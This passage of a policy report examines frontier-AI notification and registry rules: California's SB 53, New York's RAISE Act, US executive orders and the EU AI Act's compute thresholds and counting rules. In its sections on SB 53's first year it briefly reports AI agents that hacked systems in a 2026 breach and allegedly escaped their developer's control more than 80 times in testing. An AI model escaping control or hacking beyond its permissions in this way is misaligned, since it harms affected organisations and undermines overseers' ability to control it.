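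OES takes both kinds of filing through one secure website, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public can also use it to report incidents. The filings are exempt from California's public records law, though the state may share incident reports with state agencies and the federal government.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that their company has broken the law. Their reports may be the only outside check on whether a company's filings are complete, because SB 53 gives OES no power to inspect a developer's computers.

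### No notice before a training run

SB 53 does not require developers to announce a training run in advance or report that one has begun. A company meets the law's definition of a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough run, but meeting the definition does not by itself require the company to file anything. The first document is due when the company releases the model, assesses the risks of using it internally or discovers an incident.

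Suppose a large frontier developer starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on February 1, 2027, and finishes on May 20. Its staff start using the model on June 1, and the public can buy access from October 5. If the company sends OES its summaries at the end of each quarter, the first one that could cover the model is due on June 30, almost six weeks after training ended. The public transparency report is due by October 5. A company with revenue of $400 million would not have to send the June summary, and if it never released the model, it might not have to file anything.

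By contrast, under BIS's proposed rule, the company would have reported the same run in its notice of October 15, 2026, if it had planned the run by then, and again in its notice of January 15. In the EU, a developer that meant to sell the model there and estimated its compute on January 10 would have to notify the Commission by January 24.

SB 53 therefore cannot feed a registry of training runs. It could help with a registry of finished models, mainly by adding release dates and risk assessments to existing entries. OES might also learn of an unreleased model from the quarterly summaries, but only if the company chooses to identify it.

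An amendment could be short. The legislature has already defined whom the duty would cover and when a company becomes a frontier developer, and OES already has a secure website. California would have to add a deadline and form fields for estimated compute, planned dates and an identifier.

### Accepting a federal report instead

OES may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.

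A developer that wants to use the federal substitute declares this to OES. It then satisfies California's incident rules by meeting the federal ones, and it violates SB 53 if it breaks the federal ones. This applies even to non-binding federal guidance, so a developer could make that guidance a legal duty for itself by opting in. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and OES must end the arrangement if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

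The clause covers only the section on incidents. Developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports and send OES their summaries on internal use. Separately, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

For an international registry, the clause is useful mostly as a model for drafting rules that let one authority accept a filing made to another while keeping the power to punish a company that fails to file. But it mentions only federal documents, so OES could not accept a notice to the European Commission or an international body in the same way. The clause could also make California a worse source of data, because companies that now send incident reports to OES might send them only to federal authorities.

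### The yearly review

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition where that fits the purposes of SB 53. It must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both would help a registry's staff know early whose filings to expect and notice when one is missing.

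The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) lists this lack of "updateability" among its objections to copying the law at the federal level. It is a smaller problem in California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Even so, a review limited to three definitions is unlikely to produce a new duty to announce training runs.

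### New York registers developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in 2025. That version would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

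*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that much of the RAISE Act's text was copied directly from SB 53. The two laws share the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, the definition of a critical safety incident, and the core duty to publish a safety framework. In both states, the framework must cover models used only inside the company. New York can also accept a federal standard as equivalent. It did not add whistleblower protections, probably because existing state law may already provide them.

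The most important difference for a registry is that New York's law requires large developers to register. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that the final version added "reporting and registration requirements" and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to handle them. The original bill would have given the Attorney General access to companies' unredacted safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that in the final version the new office receives the reports.

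AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) describes the registration as a disclosure that includes the company's identity and principal place of business, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file. A company that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
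| Who receives reports | OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration of developers | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can change the rules | The legislature, after yearly advice | The legislature, and the new office by regulation |

New York will have the nearest American equivalent of a registry, but it will be a register of companies. Each company's disclosure identifies the business, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it also lists models or training runs. An international registry could use New York's list to identify developers to approach, but the list would provide little information about an established developer, whose entry might stay the same while it trained several frontier models.

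New York's new office might be able to require notice of planned training runs. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that it can create new transparency requirements by regulation, which California's OES cannot do. But IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes this as a power to implement the Act's provisions, and a developer could argue that an entirely new filing goes beyond that. New York is still the state that could require such notice with the least legislation.

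### Illinois and the laws' common approach

Illinois has also passed a law, S.B. 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, a list that does not include advance notice of training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites the three laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

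Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument against prescribing safety measures in a statute, but not against requiring notice of training runs. Such a notice would not dictate how a developer builds its model, and it would go out of date no faster than the framework the developer already has to publish.

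The states' similar laws keep down the cost of complying, as Phillips-Robins and Singer point out. They also mean two or three state offices may receive a report on the same incident. California's form does not have to include an identifier for the model or the incident, so anyone combining the states' files would have to match the descriptions by hand.

### The first year of SB 53

The numbers of incident reports and internal-use summaries that OES has received are not public. From January 1, 2027, the law requires OES to send the legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information on incidents. It does not require a similar report on the summaries, so outsiders may never learn how many large developers have sent them.

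The first dispute over compliance came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The group could allege a violation because SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework legally binding, but only the Attorney General could have sued.

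The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was a bigger test, and the state concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. Pho (2026) explains in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's definition, since the breach injured nobody, as far as public accounts show, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Only the clause on deception might have applied, and it requires both deception aimed at the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

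Bastians and Herbosch concluded that the EU's AI Act did require OpenAI to report the same breach. A registry that included incident reports would therefore have received this one from the EU and not from California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had earlier opposed SB 53, had asked California in August to toughen it.

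Attorney General Rob Bonta used other powers against OpenAI. He served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued it for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

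The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Attorney General's office described the answers to its subpoenas as blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court has yet to rule on these allegations, but they suggest that the state had learned little from routine filings, since Bonta would have had less need to demand a record of the incidents if OES had already held a useful one.

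### What California may add

Phillips-Robins and Singer noted in February that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law gives officials a method for analysing incident reports or reports on internal use. They were also unsure whether the states had the expertise to enforce the laws.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, treats these as choices that California still has to make. They include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports by urgency. The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws while companies hold most of the technical knowledge. It also urges California to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. (One of the co-authors has since joined OES, and another has joined Anthropic.)

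Eight days after the Carnegie report, Newsom's administration published recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards itself, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order a model shut down in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Independent bodies would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.

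That last recommendation matters most for a registry, because developers would have to disclose a training run early for an outside tester to examine the model during training. The announcement does not specify whether they would tell the state or only the tester, and it does not mention a register of training runs. Newsom has already signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. California could require those auditors to report the date and compute of each run they examine, but the legislature would first have to make the examinations compulsory.

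## What was revoked, amended or replaced, 2025 to 2026

The US has had no general federal notification duty for frontier models since January 2025, while California has been considering stricter rules. The federal government has since found other ways to learn about new models, all voluntary or improvised. The EU kept its notification duty when it amended the AI Act in 2026.

### One entry in a list of 78

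President Trump ended the federal reporting duty on his first day back in office. Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 revoked President Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, according to the legal database CounselStack's copy of the US Code, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Biden's order had lasted less than 15 months. The White House later said that Executive Order 14148 had rescinded 78 Biden orders and memoranda.

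The duty was easy to end because section 4.2 was a president's instruction to the Commerce Department. The next president could withdraw it without a vote in Congress, a public consultation or a replacement. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a future president could order similar reports just as quickly.

BIS had still not finalized its quarterly reporting rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed it as a proposal that November, and neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal appears to be public. Finalizing the rule might have delayed its repeal, because an agency normally has to give public notice and take comments before it repeals a final rule. But an unwilling administration could have kept the rule and stopped sending companies the questions, which would have left BIS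 with little more than the companies' quarterly emails.

There is also no public account of what BIS did with the answers to its January 2024 survey. The Act's confidentiality rules still protect them because those rules never depended on Biden's order. BIS may well still have the answers, but they would now reveal little about current models.

The nearest thing to a federal substitute was a pair of earlier agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give NIST access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

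### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. On June 2, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for access to such models.

According to the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold, using classified tests of cyber capabilities. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that the review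 period was 90 days before companies lobbied against it.

The first step comes closest to what a registry of training runs needs, because a developer could approach the government while a model is still in training. But doing so is voluntary, and the threshold is classified, so the developer cannot check it in advance. The 2024 rule would have used a published compute figure, which companies could have checked their plans against.

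The new arrangement also has a weaker legal basis. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, but Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute that would allow a mandatory review, as the law and policy journal Just Security notes. The new order expressly bars using its framework section to create a licensing requirement.

Agencies finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its terms from people briefed on White House meetings. The framework covers only closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part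 in the review, so a registry's staff would have no single office to ask for the records.

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued a few weeks later (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on October 30 the government declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

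Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated July 31, and another is a seven-page draft executive order from May. The other 28 are messages to AI laboratories, all but one of them emails, identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government argues that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and would expose confidential commercial information.

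Those messages began on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore already clearing partners before they had a finished document to apply. The index also mentions that the government drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. So companies do send Washington sensitive information about frontier models, although nothing in the index resembles a list of models or training runs. (Protect Democracy had not asked for one, so it could exist.)

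In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A registry could not rely on American information without answers to both questions.

### Export controls on two models

On June 12, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could also act without a developer's consent. It sent Anthropic a letter directing the company to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were and even if they worked for US companies. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day.

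The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, with no public comment period, and BIS had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The Harvard Law Review notes that it is still unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

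The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On June 26, Anthropic said it could offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Tech Policy Press quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was open to the public worldwide by July 1.

OpenAI held back its new models without receiving such a letter. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and by July 8 the administration had approved a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the Anthropic letter served as an implicit threat and that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

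That seems a fair description of the pressure on companies, even if a court might not call it a licence. But the government may still lack a good record of frontier models. A licensing office normally receives applications in a standard form and keeps them on file. Here, officials and companies have been negotiating over one model at a time, shortly before release, under rules that outsiders cannot read. The government may know a lot about Mythos 5 but very little about a model that a quieter company is training for its own use.

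### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government has also tried to limit what the states can require. Congress left a preemption clause out of the annual defence bill for 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes, and President Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. According to the law firm Baker Botts, this one instead makes about $21 billion in federal money conditional on states not keeping "onerous" AI laws. It also asks the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. This request has little bearing on SB 53, which does not set rules for how a model answers.

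A third part of the order, which could matter more to a registry, directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would displace conflicting state laws. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, notes that the order gives no further details. The FCC's chairman had earlier suggested using a section of the Communications Act that limits state rules on telecommunications services, but it is far from obvious that an AI model is such a service. Morrison Foerster thinks it is uncertain how many state laws the administration could invalidate without new powers from Congress.

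Congress has discussed granting them. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use one. A document from Trahan's office says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

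The draft would carry much of SB 53 into federal law. It keeps the revenue threshold, the duty to publish safety frameworks and the figures that define catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could enforce the standards, and fines would rise to as much as $1 million a day. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill turns the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

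The ceiling is the more serious problem for a registry. A duty to announce a training run clearly regulates development, so if Congress passed the draft as written, California probably could not add one for three years. New York's registration of developers might also be at risk, unless the federal law took it over.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a stronger bill in September, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block a release, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published a text.

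A government that could block releases would need to know about models in advance, so such a law could give a registry a better federal source than any since 2023. Nobody outside the talks has seen the text, so outsiders don't know whether it would require notice before training or only before release. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, and the state laws have not been repealed.

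### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, mainly to simplify some duties and delay others. The delayed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have postponed them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Omnibus also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

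The notification duty in Article 52 has the same wording as in 2024, and the AI Office's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on the date set in the original Act.

Even so, the Omnibus shows that EU law can change quickly. Politicians reopened the Act less than two years after adopting it, before many of its duties had started to apply. Another package could reach the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission can also adjust the 10^25 threshold itself, which is quicker, although Parliament or the Council can object. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer trigger a notice automatically, even though the text of Article 52 would be unchanged.

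### Who could end each source of filings

| Source | Legal basis | Who could end it alone | Information already filed | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting, 2023 to 2025 | Executive order relying on the Defense Production Act | The President, who did | Survey answers confidential; no public account of their fate | No general federal duty; voluntary access since 2026 |
| US access framework, 2026 | Executive order with no supporting statute | The President; a developer can also decline to take part | All 30 requested records withheld | None needed so far |
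| EU notification | EU regulation | Nobody, though the Commission can adjust the threshold | Held by the AI Office, with no public list | None needed so far |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | Nobody; the legislature could repeal it and Congress could preempt it | Incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential at OES | Federal drafts would take over parts of it |
| China's filings | Departmental regulations | The CAC and the departments that issued the rules with it | Basic entries public, the rest kept by the CAC | None needed so far |
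| OECD reports | None | Each company, for its own reports | Published in full | None needed so far |

The duties that survived were the ones that took longest to make. The European Parliament and the Council had to agree on the AI Act, and California's legislature had to pass a new bill that the governor would sign after he vetoed an earlier one. Undoing either law takes similar effort.

China is an exception. Although departments there can change their own regulations fairly easily, they have used that freedom to extend the filing system, which gives the CAC advance knowledge of what chatbots will tell the public. A duty can evidently last without a strong legal basis if the government wants the information. The Trump administration did not want the reports that Biden's order would have produced, but by mid-2026 it was looking for another way to see new models early.

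Publication affects what outsiders can still read after a duty ends. If the OECD closed its scheme, anyone who had saved the 60 reports could still read them. If the EU repealed Article 52, the notices might stay with the AI Office indefinitely, and outsiders would have no list of what it held. An international registry would therefore be safer keeping its own copy of each agreed entry than linking to a national database.

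### Losing the main source overnight

One reading of these events is that a registry fed by national law can suddenly lose its main source. The American case supports much of this. The leading frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are mostly American. One line in a list of revocations ended the plan for a rule that would have covered their training runs whether or not they planned to sell the models, and no other authority had that reach.

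The reporting system that the United States lost in January 2025 was still mostly a plan. BIS had collected one round of survey answers and had not begun quarterly reporting, so a registry set up in 2024 would have lost almost no US information. The episode shows that an executive order is a weak foundation for a registry, but it is poor evidence about statutes. The two statutory regimes that cover frontier models, in the EU and California, have kept their core duties so far.

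A registry could still lose filings even if the statute requiring them is not repealed. Congress could preempt a state law, or the Commission could raise a threshold. SB 53 allows companies to follow equivalent federal incident rules, so their reports might go to a federal agency instead of California. A registry's staff would have to watch for changes like these.

### Whether Brussels kept the record

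Overlapping duties may usefully protect the record against a second US revocation. Since August 2, 2025, American developers that sell in Europe have had to notify the European Commission, regardless of US rules. The EU's threshold is also a tenth of the American one, so any training run large enough to report to BIS would also be large enough to report to the Commission.

More than six months passed between the revocation of the US notification duty and the start of the EU duty. Suppose an American company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP from March to June 2025 and released it in Europe that July. It would not have had to notify the US government. Because the model was on the EU market before August 2, 2025, the company would have until August 2, 2027, to comply with the EU's rules. For about two years, neither the US nor the EU would require notice of one of the largest models of its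 time.

The EU notification duty has been in place since August 2025, but there is no public list of models, so nobody outside the AI Office can confirm that its record is complete or see which American companies have filed notices.

The EU duty is also narrower than BIS's rule would have been. It does not cover computing clusters, and it may not cover a model that an American laboratory trains in a separate run and keeps in-house.

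Another weakness, as the events of June 2026 suggest, is that the European duty depends more on Washington than it appears to. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later because of the export controls. A notice already filed in Brussels would have survived, since it is only a document. But the duty to file depends on a company placing its model on the European market or planning to. If a future BIS letter barred foreigners from a model before its release, the developer could argue that it no longer had such a plan and did not have to notify the Commission. The US decision that kept the model out of Europe could therefore also prevent Europe from having a record of it.

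## How the compute thresholds and counting rules differ

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. BIS, the European Commission and California's legislature also differ on which computation counts, and two of the three leave much of that question open. The same model can therefore exceed 10^26 FLOP under one set of rules but not under another.

### What goes into the total

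| | BIS proposal | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 in a training run | More than 10^25 in total | More than 10^26 in total |
| One multiplication plus one addition | Two operations | Two, judging by the formula | Not specified |
| Integer operations | Count | Unclear | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count as training, with no rule on adding stages together | Count | Count |
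| Private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| An earlier developer's compute | Not mentioned | Counts towards the model | Counts towards the model, but probably not towards the new developer |

Most of the computation in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. BIS specified in the Federal Register that this counts as two operations, which it called the industry convention. The Commission's rule of thumb uses the same convention. California's SB 53 doesn't specify how to count these steps. A developer that counted each multiplication and addition together as one operation would halve its total, which would put a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations below the state's threshold.

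Chips can also calculate with whole numbers (integers), or with decimals (floating-point numbers) stored in fewer digits, which is faster but less exact. BIS and California explicitly count integer operations. The EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, though the European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever the floating-point precision. A developer therefore can't reduce its EU total by using less precise arithmetic, but it is less clear whether integer operations count.

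The bigger differences concern compute used outside the main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. The researchers would count both. California's wording ("computing for" reinforcement learning) probably covers both too, but this isn't explicit in the statute.

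Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But if an entire data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, none of its compute counts. The Commission also excludes compute used for safety tests, for research that only adds to the staff's knowledge, and for helper models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

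The Commission's exclusion for distillation could leave a lot of compute uncounted. In distillation, a small model is trained to imitate a larger "parent" model, and the parent's training compute does not count towards the small model's total. A company could spend 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a parent, keep it in-house and sell a distilled version that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The product would be below all three thresholds, although much of its ability came from a model far above them. BIS's rule would have covered the parent's training run, and California's definition of a frontier model also covers the parent. The EU's notification duty might cover neither model if the parent never reached the market.

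### One model, three answers

Take a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters that trains on 3.5 × 10^13 tokens. "Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The Commission offers its formula for dense models, but it also works as an approximation here if the developer enters only the active parameters:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP

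If the model's total parameter count were eight times its active count and the developer entered the total, the compute estimate would be 6.7 × 10^26, eight times too high.

After pre-training, the developer adds reinforcement learning. It also generated some private training data.

| Stage | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
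| Private synthetic data | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.09 × 10^26 |

In the EU, pre-training alone uses more than eight times the threshold compute. The later stages change only the compute figure in the notice, which would be 1.1 × 10^26 after rounding.

Under California's SB 53, the model counts as a frontier model only because the law adds the compute for later reinforcement learning to that for pre-training, which puts the total 4 percent above the threshold. Compute for synthetic data may or may not count, but the model exceeds the threshold without it. Under the definition in AGORA's copy of the law, the company is a frontier developer from the start of training if it already plans the reinforcement learning. Otherwise, it becomes one when it decides to add that stage.

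Under BIS's proposed rule, whether the company had to report would have depended on the meaning of "training run". BIS defined it as any process by which a model learns from data, and gave pre-training and fine-tuning as examples. If those are two processes, the model had one run of 8.4 × 10^25 and another of 2 × 10^25, and neither would have been reportable. If they are parts of one process, the total is 1.04 × 10^26, and the company would have had to report it. BIS could have settled this in a final rule, but as the text stood, a company could reasonably have argued that it did not have to report.

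Errors in the estimate could also determine whether a model near 10^26 is counted as exceeding it. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer could therefore honestly report a true total of 1.09 × 10^26 as anything from about 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. This is harmless in the EU, where the whole range is far above the threshold, but a registry that used EU notices to identify models above 10^26 would sometimes misclassify them.

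### Crossing the thresholds in days

A computing cluster at BIS's reporting threshold, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and about 2.9 days to reach 10^25. The pre-training in the example would take 24 days.

Much larger clusters now exist. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If one training run could use the whole site at 40 percent of the H100's peak speed, as given in the Commission's annex, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours and 10^26 in just over four days.

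A training run that barely exceeds the EU's threshold can finish well within the two weeks the developer has to notify the Commission. A run at 10^26 can too, if the cluster is large enough.

### When another company did most of the training

Under the European Commission's test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Companies often adapt others' models, but the Commission expects them to cross this threshold only in exceptional circumstances. If the original posed systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

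Consider a firm that takes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it on legal documents, using 6 × 10^22. None of the three regimes would make the firm file anything about the model's size or training:

- The EU line is a third of the original compute, or 4 × 10^25, and the firm is nowhere near it.
- BIS would have looked at the firm's own run, which is far below 10^26.
- In California, the model is a frontier model because the original run counts towards its total. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and this firm used hardly any.

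California's definition of a developer is a little untidy. It refers back to the definition of a model, which includes the original training run, so someone could argue that all 1.2 × 10^26 operations count toward the firm's total. That reading would make thousands of small businesses frontier developers, which seems unlikely for a law meant to spare companies behind the frontier.

If the firm increased its compute to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would become a provider in the EU and have to notify the Commission, but would probably remain outside the Californian definition and the BIS rule. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a fixed threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, that is close to the EU threshold of one third of the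 original model's compute. For one trained with 5 × 10^26, the EU threshold rises to about 1.7 × 10^26, more than five times the SB 1047 figure.

Under the EU rule, whether a firm must notify can also depend on whether it knows how much compute the original model took. If the firm can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original posed systemic risk, the firm instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. So a firm that uses 5 × 10^24 to modify the 1.2 × 10^26 model has to notify the Commission only if it can't determine the original figure. A registry that disclosed training compute to such firms would spare some of them a filing.

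There seems to be a gap just below the EU threshold as well. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the first company stayed under the threshold, and the second spent less than a third of the original compute. On the Commission's criteria, neither appears to owe a notice. (The criteria are only indicative, so the Commission could still decide otherwise.)

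### South Korea's uncertain threshold

South Korea may have adopted the American figure. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cooley, reports that the science ministry's notice on the decree set the threshold for "high-performance AI" at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP or more. Operators of such systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the law firm ZwillGen, adds that a system must also meet other conditions, including one concerning state-of-the-art technology.

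However, Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes the decree signed on January 21 as omitting the safety provisions in earlier drafts, which seems to conflict with the two law firms' accounts. Until someone resolves the conflict by checking the Korean text, 10^26 is best treated as the figure the ministry announced. Even if that threshold is in force, meeting it alone would not put a system in the category, so a registry couldn't assume that the South Korean and Californian rules cover the same models.

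### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's most recent public list has 33 models with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that might reach that level. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so these counts are now minimums. In a later summary, Epoch lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run, and estimates that the compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year.

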